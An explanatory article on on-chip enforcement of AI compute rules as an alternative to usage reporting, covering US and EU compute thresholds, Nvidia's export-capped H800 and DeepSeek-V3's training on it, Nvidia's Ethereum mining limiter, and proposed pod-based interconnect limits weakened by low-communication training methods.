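# On-chip enforcement of AI compute rules as an alternative to usage reporting

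## Two ways to apply a rule to an AI chip

A government can apply a rule on the use of AI chips in two ways. Under usage reporting, an operator, a vendor or the chip itself tells the government or another outside party how someone used the computing power. Under local enforcement, the chip, or hardware attached to it, blocks or slows forbidden work without sending usage data to anyone. The best-known computing thresholds in AI law rely on reporting. Local enforcement is still mostly a proposal, though chip makers have built a few limits into products. It has drawn interest since 2023 because it might enforce a limit without anyone looking inside a company's data centre.

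### Accelerators and the links between them

The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training AI models and running them once trained (inference). Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 3,000 years, or 10,000 H100s about four months. Actual runs take considerably longer because they often reach less than half the peak speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer used at the time.

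Developers divide the training data, and usually the model, among these chips. Each chip calculates corrections to the model from its own share, and the chips must combine those corrections before the next step. A training run repeats this many thousands of times, so slow links between chips leave expensive hardware idle. Data centres therefore connect the chips with a fast interconnect, whose speed engineers measure in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A regulator who cannot restrict the chips themselves can try to restrict these links instead.

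AI chips became a point of regulation because, unlike data and algorithms, which can be copied freely, they are physical objects that only one party can possess at a time. Few companies can make them. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, which suggests that a rule could cover them without affecting the rest of the electronics industry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are detectable because they draw so much power, and that regulators can count the floating-point operations (FLOP). This count is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes a weaker one as more efficient algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations.

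### What developers have had to report

The United States set a reporting duty by Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models with potential for serious misuse. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe:

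- their current and planned training activities, and how they secured them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

Even if they weren't training anything, cluster owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any single-site cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and internal networking above 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is roughly 100,000 H100s, which at full speed would pass 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

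These duties lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the rescinded order. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, not a computing power threshold.

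The European Union's threshold is in force. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is presumed to be one of the most capable and therefore a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The notification includes the estimated amount of compute and the estimation method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory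 body for such models.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

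All of this depends on figures the developer calculates. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes two methods in the Commission's guidance. A provider can track its use of accelerators, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed perform just over 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can instead estimate compute from the model's architecture. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and by six, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

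Either calculation is easy to check if the inputs are true, but the inputs come from the developer's own records. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK (which relies on voluntary testing) had built an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be careful, but the Commission's power to evaluate a finished model helps less, because testing what a model can do does not reveal how many operations went into training it.

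### A chip that stops by itself

Hardware could supply the missing measurement. Ansari, citing work at the research organisation RAND, notes that the H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic over its links and power. For reporting, a data centre could read a counter and send the total to a regulator. For local enforcement, engineers could add a circuit that halts the chip when the total reaches a maximum.

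A rule might limit an exported accelerator to 10²¹ FLOP, which an H100 running at top speed would perform in between eleven and twelve days. Under reporting, the regulator receives a usage figure, asks questions if it is too high, and acts after the event. Under local enforcement, the chip stops at 10²¹ FLOP without sending any message outside the building. This keeps private whether the owner was training a chatbot or forecasting the weather, but the limit applies to both, and the weather forecaster cannot explain the difference to an official.

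The existing counters would not be enough for this. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, since they can be accessed through firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip). A credible limit needs firmware that the owner cannot replace with a more permissive version, and a way for the chip to verify that instructions are genuine.

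### Signatures, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation

Nearly all the designs are based on digital signatures. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have, and uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key issued the message and that nobody has altered it since. Changing a single character makes the check fail. The signature does not hide the message. A manufacturer can store its public key permanently in a chip, and an owner who reads it out cannot use it to sign anything.

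Secure boot applies this check to the chip's own software. When the power comes on, a small program in permanent memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before letting it run, so modified firmware does not start. Each piece of software can check the next in the same way. Phones rely on related protections. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms stop people from installing unauthorised applications.

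Secure boot also accepts old firmware, because its signature is still valid. If version 3 has a flaw that lets owners escape a limit and version 4 fixes it, an owner could reinstall version 3. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip that can only go up, and blocking any firmware below it. An owner could still decline to install version 4, so CNAS proposes a security module that would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date.

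In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, firmware or activity, which an outsider can check. The outsider usually sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can replay an old statement. According to CNAS, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Attestation needs better-protected hardware than signature checking does, because the chip holds a secret key that its owner may have a reason to extract.

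Google checks chips that it controls, but a government enforcing any on-chip rule would be checking chips held by companies that may want to evade it. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these protections typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. In 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately.

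### Three degrees of silence

A chip that enforces a rule locally may still exchange messages with the outside world, and the designs differ in how many they need.

In some chips, the manufacturer builds a fixed limit into the hardware. The limit applies even without a network connection, and the chip never sends or receives information about the rule. As a result, outsiders learn nothing from the chip after the sale, and nobody can loosen the limit for a trustworthy buyer or tighten it when circumstances change.

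Other chips run only while they hold a valid operating licence, a signed message that allows a set amount of work or running time. The licensing authority, whoever holds the private key that signs these licences, can decline to renew them. The chip doesn't have to send any information, since it only checks a signature. But if each licence works on only one chip, the authority knows which chips it has licensed and when someone last requested a licence for each.

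A chip may also have to prove something about itself, for example that it runs approved firmware, before it receives a licence or exchanges data with another chip. This remains local enforcement as long as the proof covers only the chip's identity and condition. If the chip attests to an outside party how many operations it has performed or which data it has processed, it is reporting usage, however strong the cryptography. CNAS wants its security module both to enforce licences and to let developers credibly report large training runs.

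### Where the proposals came from

The US government raised both approaches in a single document. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened its limits on selling advanced chips abroad and asked for public comments in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS asked how cloud companies could identify customers who were developing large dual-use models, and what further rules would be feasible. It then asked for technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train such models, and offered to consider exempting chips with such limits from the controls.

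BIS sketched one possible product, with up to 256 accelerators connected by fast links. Data could cross the product's boundary at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key in a tamperproof part of its silicon. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models. BIS wanted proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, timing and demand.

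The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) announced that the deadline for comments had moved to 17 January 2024. In a CNAS report published on 8 January, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that export controls had to be sweeping to work, which hurt American firms and alienated partner countries, and that smugglers were getting around them anyway. They argued that controls built into the chip could be narrower, aimed at particular users and uses. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, came out on 18 January, with a subtitle that repeats the wording of the BIS question almost exactly. It examines which export-control aims such mechanisms could support, how attackers might compromise them and what protection would help.

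Privacy soon became a motive alongside trade. A second report from CNAS (2024), published that December, warned that without export controls, keeping advanced AI away from malicious uses could require "an intrusive surveillance regime", and it presented hardware mechanisms as a possible way to achieve a better trade-off. It is less certain how far these mechanisms could replace export controls. O'Gara and colleagues, whose work grew out of an August 2024 workshop, thought the mechanisms might spare additional countries from restrictions. They wrote that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware to roll back existing controls, and would probably want other layers of defence as well.

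## Limits already sold: Nvidia's export chips and its mining limiter

Before BIS asked for proposals in October 2023, Nvidia had sold two kinds of chips with built-in limits. Its A800 and H800 accelerators, made for China, exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100 they were based on. Some of its graphics cards for gamers ran at about half speed when their software detected Ethereum mining, which earns cryptocurrency by doing calculations. Both limits count as local enforcement because neither depended on sending usage data to anyone, and both have a track record, unlike most of the later proposals.

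### The 600 GB/s threshold

In October 2022 BIS began requiring an export licence for the most capable accelerators sold to China, and warned that it would refuse most applications. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. It had to be able to transfer data at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all connections except those to working memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers being processed. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. For both figures, BIS would use the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

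BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to supercomputers and advanced AI. Link speed served as a proxy for the ability to build them, since slow links hamper a large cluster much more than a small group of chips.

Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and had 600 GB/s links, so it only just crossed both thresholds. The newer H100 scored about 16,000 and had 900 GB/s links. To bring the H100 under the arithmetic threshold, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by more than two-thirds. Slowing the links was enough to avoid the licence requirement without slowing the arithmetic used in AI.

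Nvidia put the A800 into production in the third quarter of 2022 with links of 400 GB/s, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that its other main specifications were virtually the same as the A100's. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds that Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

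| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, October 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 | no | yes |

Nvidia had less room under the threshold than the table suggests, because BIS also counted the chip's connection to its host server. On the H800, that connection adds about 128 GB/s and brings the total to 528 GB/s.

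The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a slow setting that owners could reverse in software would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia told reporters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The cap was therefore fixed and needed no messages to or from the chip after the sale.

### BIS drops the interconnect test

The exemption lasted about a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test. From then on, a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, however slow the chip's links. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which relates a chip's arithmetic speed to its area. Without it, a manufacturer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones that each scored below the limit.

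The law firm Baker McKenzie described the changes as a way to counter workarounds. Another firm, Simpson Thacher (2023), wrote that the new rules would capture chips "tailor-made for China", and named the A800 and H800. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reproduced a list of affected products that includes both chips and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Federal Register. In the same document, BIS outlined its 1 GB/s limit on data leaving a group of accelerators. A single H800 can send 200 GB/s in each direction, so BIS was abandoning a mild limit on link speed while asking industry whether a far stricter one would work. BIS could stop new sales of the H800, but the chips already in Chinese data centres kept running as before.

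### Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best evidence of what the cap achieved comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) said V3 performed comparably to leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a range of standard tests.

The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour). About 2.66 million of these went to the main training run, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 chips, the full training would take about 57 days. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding its earlier research and experiments.

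*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some observers have doubted these figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the training run at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, based on the model's size and a standard rule for how much data such a model needs. That makes DeepSeek's figure plausible for the final run, but the estimate doesn't cover how many chips the company owned or what it spent on earlier experiments. The estimate is less than a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so a regulator relying on that figure alone would not have expected a notification either.

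#### Where the cap applied

DeepSeek's cluster had 256 servers, each with eight H800s. The chips within a server communicated over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. The export cap applied to this connection. Chips in different servers communicated over InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, with one network card per chip.

The H800's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, so each chip could send at most 200 GB/s, and Zhao and colleagues achieved about 160 GB/s. An InfiniBand card could send 50 GB/s, or about 40 GB/s in practice. Even after Nvidia capped them, the links inside a server were about four times as fast as the links between servers, which were still the main obstacle to training across many servers.

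V3's design made that obstacle worse. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But the experts are spread over many chips, so in nearly every layer each token has to travel to the chips holding its experts and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculations, so chips that alternated between the two would have been idle about half the time.

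#### The engineering spent on communication

DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this mainly by writing a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates with one batch of data while it sends and receives another. This overlap hides most of the communication time but requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters in memory.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over eight servers during training, so in the worst case a token would have to cross the slow InfiniBand network to all eight servers. DeepSeek halved that worst case by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the other chips in that server that need it. DeepSeek also sent some of the data as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved its volume.

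DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, for moving data. Its engineers hand-tuned low-level instructions so that this would interfere less with the chip's other work. DeepSeek also asked chip makers to give the job to dedicated hardware in future.

Only some of this effort was a response to the export cap, since DeepSeek would have needed an efficient way to send tokens between servers on H100s too. Zhao and colleagues link the cap more directly to DeepSeek's decision about tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within a layer among several chips and requires very frequent exchanges between them. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because the capped links made it inefficient. The engineers reduced the model's memory needs so that they could do without it.

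#### How much the cap cost

Nobody has reported training DeepSeek's V3 on H100s, so it is hard to estimate how much the slower links affected training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. Most of the gap in GPU-hours exists because V3 required about a tenth as much arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't show that the cap made no difference. Both companies used roughly 15 trillion tokens, but according to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama.

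The H800s therefore did about as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as Meta's H100s. But DeepSeek did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Slow links may have offset some of that gain, but the two models and their training software are too different for the comparison to show how much.

### A cap aimed at a proxy

DeepSeek left the cap intact and wrote software that depended less on the H800's links, which ran at the permitted speed throughout. The cap worked as local enforcement, but it did not stop Chinese developers from training a model close to the best of its day, because link speed was only a proxy for the ability to train one. That proxy depended on how people trained models in 2022, and engineers had strong reasons to change their methods.

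*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt the improvement of language models in the countries they target. The H800 is weak evidence for this because its limits were mild. They left the chip's AI arithmetic untouched, and its capped links were still several times faster than the network between servers. V3 does not show what would have happened if the links had run at a hundredth of that speed, where developers would need training methods that communicate far less.

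It also doesn't show that limiting the number of chips is useless. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 accelerators, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money. A Chinese AI company has an interest in saying so, but the size of the cluster fits the claim. DeepSeek seems to have found it easier to work with slow links than to get more chips.

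Link speed may matter more when a company runs a finished model than when it trains one. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the output speed of a model like V3, assuming each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, a chip exchanges about 6 megabytes (32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes), which takes 121 microseconds at InfiniBand's 50 GB/s. The chips process two batches in turn, so each layer takes twice that time, and 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. Each user would therefore get at most 67 tokens per second. On a newer Nvidia system that connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. These figures are idealised and untested, and the 50 GB/s is the speed of the network card, not the export cap. They suggest, however, that a strict cap meant to prevent large training runs would also slow down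 ordinary use of large models.

### Export rules since 2023

US policy has since moved away from limiting links. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with the H100's full 900 GB/s links but much slower arithmetic. On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, with case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites estimates that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20 and that China could buy almost a million of them. Exporters must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to collect a 25% tariff. Exporters must also document who will use the chips, including remotely,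 and prevent unauthorised access. None of these conditions depends on a limit inside the chip. BIS did not follow up on sales of the earlier, slower chips, but it now relies on paperwork that Tang and Tran expect to be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

### The Ethereum mining limiter

Nvidia introduced its other limit, the mining limiter, on its own initiative. In early 2021 the Ethereum network still paid people to run a repetitive calculation, and the more attempts, or hashes, a computer made per second, the more its owner could expect to earn. Graphics cards were very good at this, so miners bought large numbers of them and gamers struggled to find any. Some manufacturers had earlier tried to divert miners by selling cards without a display output, which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* called "a poor band-aid".

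Nvidia decided to make its gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the RTX 3060, due on 25 February, would come with a driver (the software a computer uses to control its graphics card) that detected "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by around 50%. Games and other software would run at full speed. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards that could not display graphics.

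The limiter covered only Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives, because Nvidia thought other cryptocurrencies added little to demand. The company relied on what a spokesman described as a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware to stop miners from getting around the limiter by writing their own driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* expected programmers to find a way round it anyway, because there was money in doing so, and noted that owners of older cards could avoid it by keeping their old drivers.

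Within weeks, Nvidia itself released a developer driver that disabled the limiter on some RTX 3060 systems. In mid-March the company admitted that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", as reported in Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The handshake did not prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia, and a signature can prove who released software but not whether they meant to release it.

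A later driver restored the limiter, and Nvidia required that version for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. Warren reported in *Nvidia is nerfing new RTX 3080 and 3070 cards* that the company also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards already sold were harder to limit, since their owners had little reason to install a driver that would slow the cards down.

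By the spring of 2022, developers of mining software had defeated the limiter, and the restricted cards could mine at full speed. That September Ethereum stopped using mining, which left the limiter without a purpose, and Nvidia removed it from its drivers soon afterwards.

### Limiting a speed and recognising a workload

The H800 caps a physical quantity, the speed of its link to other chips, at 400 GB/s. The cap applies whatever the data is for, so the chip doesn't need to classify its workload. A regulator could buy one H800, measure the speed and have good reason to expect the same from the others. But the cap also slows work nobody wanted to restrict, such as a weather simulation spread over many chips.

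Nvidia's mining limiter was meant to slow only miners, so its software had to recognise mining. Such software can miss the forbidden work or slow down a permitted program that resembles it. Miners also controlled their own programs, so they could keep changing them until the limiter no longer responded. On an H800, the links run at 400 GB/s however the owner rewrites a program. The owner can only make the program send less data over them, as DeepSeek did.

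Mining was also a fairly easy workload to recognise. Ethereum's algorithm was public and fixed, and a miner whose software computed anything else would earn nothing. AI developers, by contrast, can change the structure of a model, the precision of its numbers or the order of its calculations and still get a useful result, which makes it harder to tell from the chip's activity alone what it is being used for.

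In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes operating licences that would switch a chip on or off. Petrie expects these to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter because the chip would not have to distinguish between types of work. Petrie also argues that designers should worry most about attacks that someone can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. An attack of this kind defeated the mining limiter. Once one group had written the software, any miner could download it. Altering the links of an H800, if anyone managed it, might mean working on each chip separately.

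Nvidia could repair the mining limiter, extend it to new cards and eventually withdraw it by releasing new drivers, but a single mistaken driver release also switched it off. The H800's cap could not be switched off this way, but when BIS changed its mind in 2023, it had no way to tighten the cap on chips already sold.

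## Restricting which chips can exchange data at high speed

The H800's links ran at the same reduced speed whatever they connected to. A limit can instead depend on the connected device, so that an accelerator exchanges data at full speed within a small authorised group of chips, called its pod, and very slowly with everything else. The owner could still train small models and run fairly large ones, but would struggle to combine thousands of chips for a single training run.

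### The fixed set

In one version of this idea, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND called the fixed set, the manufacturer decides which chips belong to a pod, and membership does not change after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues describe pods whose chips are authorised in advance to connect only with each other. A root of trust, a protected part of the hardware that the security checks rely on, guards this arrangement. The chips also check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect one.

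In its October 2023 request for comments, BIS sketched a version in which up to 256 accelerators shared fast links and no more than 1 GB/s could cross the group's boundary. Ansari traces the limit discussed in later proposals, less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised pod, to that request. In DeepSeek's cluster, each H800 had its own 50 GB/s network card, so 256 of them could together send 12,800 GB/s to the rest of the cluster, which is 12,800 times the BIS limit.

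The H100 already has the fast links that a pod needs, but Ansari notes that the restriction at the pod's boundary does not exist yet. He considers such limits speculative if built into chips but feasible in the near term if imposed through outside equipment.

### The adjustable cap

If each chip can connect only to a fixed set of other chips, every buyer gets a pod of the same size. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which could let a university connect 64 chips and an approved AI developer connect 10,000 of the same chips. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its partner's identity before exchanging data. It accepts partners only up to a set number or a set total bandwidth. A trusted body, such as a regulator, must authorise any increase in the cap. The chips check the current cap periodically and restrict or close their connections if the regulator has lowered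 it.

The difficulty is counting the chips. The processor that manages a server can detect the connections inside that server but may have no information about the wider network. A network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly attached to it. In one common way of combining results, the chips form a ring and each exchanges data only with its two neighbours. Each chip has two partners whether the ring contains eight chips or 8,000, so a cap on direct partners does not by itself cap the size of the cluster.

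Cluster management software covers the whole cluster, and Nvidia already supplies several such programs. But the cluster's owner controls the software, and data centres mix equipment from different suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could require this software everywhere without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it.

### Encrypted interconnect

Encryption could limit the size of a cluster without any device having to map how the chips are connected. Each accelerator would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and only chips with the right key could read it. If the key supplier issued keys to 256 chips, a 257th could receive the data but not decrypt it. The supplier wouldn't need to see the data, but it would learn which chips the owner wants to group together.

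The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between the chip and its host server, and O'Gara and colleagues think Nvidia would probably have to add similar circuits for its NVLink connections. Nvidia may do so for commercial reasons, because encrypted links would also protect a customer's model from theft while it runs on many chips. Without those circuits, chips could challenge one another at random intervals to prove their identity, but this would probably be less secure.

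All these designs share a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who compromised a few devices might be able to join pods meant to stay separate. With other mechanisms, the owner would have to compromise every chip. The limit must also cover every route by which data can leave a chip, including slower ones that engineers would not normally use for training.

### Replacing failed chips

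Accelerators and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace units regularly. If 2% of chips failed each year, a pod of 256 would lose about five. In a strict fixed set, the remaining chips would not exchange data at high speed with a replacement, so the pod would shrink until the owner replaced all of it.

A manufacturer could include spare chips in the pod from the start, but the owner would pay for hardware that mostly sat idle. Alternatively, the manufacturer could sign a message admitting a particular new chip, but the owner would then depend on the manufacturer for repairs, and attackers could target the admission procedure. The manufacturer would also have to make sure that the old chip was out of use, or each repair could add to the owner's stock of working chips. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a pod's membership can be updated securely.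 Replacing chips is easier with the adjustable cap, since a new chip already has an identity that the others can check.

### What a 1 GB/s boundary does to training

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on several pods of 128 H100s. Each pod holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, an arrangement known as data parallelism. After every step, the pods average their gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter. The example assumes that:

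- each gradient is a 16-bit number, so a full set takes up 140 GB;
- each pod sends its own set and receives the average, which makes about 280 GB;
- the boundary carries 1 GB/s, counting both directions together;
- the calculations for one step take 10 seconds, roughly what 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed need for 1.2 million tokens;
- the pods wait for the exchange to finish before they start the next step.

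The exchange takes 280 seconds, so each step lasts 290 seconds instead of 10. Training takes 29 times as long, so a two-month run would take almost five years. BIS's wording would have allowed a looser rule that limited data in only one direction. If the 1 GB/s limit applied only to outgoing data, the exchange would take about 140 seconds and training would take 15 times as long.

Sending text across the boundary takes much less bandwidth. At four bytes per token, 1 GB/s carries 250 million tokens a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses figures from Meta that imply about 40,000 tokens a second for 128 H100s reading prompts with Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. A pod could therefore answer users at full speed while using a tiny fraction of its permitted bandwidth.

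### Exchanging data less often

The 29-fold slowdown depends on the pods exchanging gradients after every step, which isn't necessary. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their accumulated changes. Each exchange involves the same amount of data, but exchanges are far less frequent.

| Steps between exchanges | Calculation (seconds) | Exchange (seconds) | Training time compared with no exchange |
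|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 280 | 29 times |
| 30 | 300 | 280 | 1.93 times |
| 100 | 1,000 | 280 | 1.28 times |
| 500 | 5,000 | 280 | 1.06 times |

With 500 steps between exchanges, the boundary adds only about 6% to the time the developer needs. If the pods can keep calculating while they send data, most of that added time disappears.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives similar figures for a model with 5 billion parameters trained across two data centres. It puts the bandwidth needed to keep chips calculating 90% of the time at 183 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism, if each step takes one second. The paper's own method needs 3 gigabits per second, or 0.75 if it sends the data as 4-bit numbers. A 1 GB/s boundary carries 8 gigabits per second.

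Saving bandwidth this way can make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The evidence for 500 steps between exchanges comes from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps as with ordinary training. In later work with 1.1 billion parameters, the result was slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500.

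The loss also grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports in its review *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies, Epoch AI estimates that a developer would need six times as much computing for the same performance. 100,000 accelerators in pods of 256 would hold about 390 copies, which on the same trend would need roughly three times as much computing. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measurement at eight copies, but they suggest that a fixed set might hinder training more by wasting computing than by making chips wait.

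### Training runs over the internet

The most demanding tests of low-communication training come from groups that train models over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with a data exchange after every step would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites computed independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent seven minutes exchanging data as 8-bit numbers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted INTELLECT-1 among the largest runs of this kind, along with Nous Research's Consilience 40B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research. All used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models of the time.

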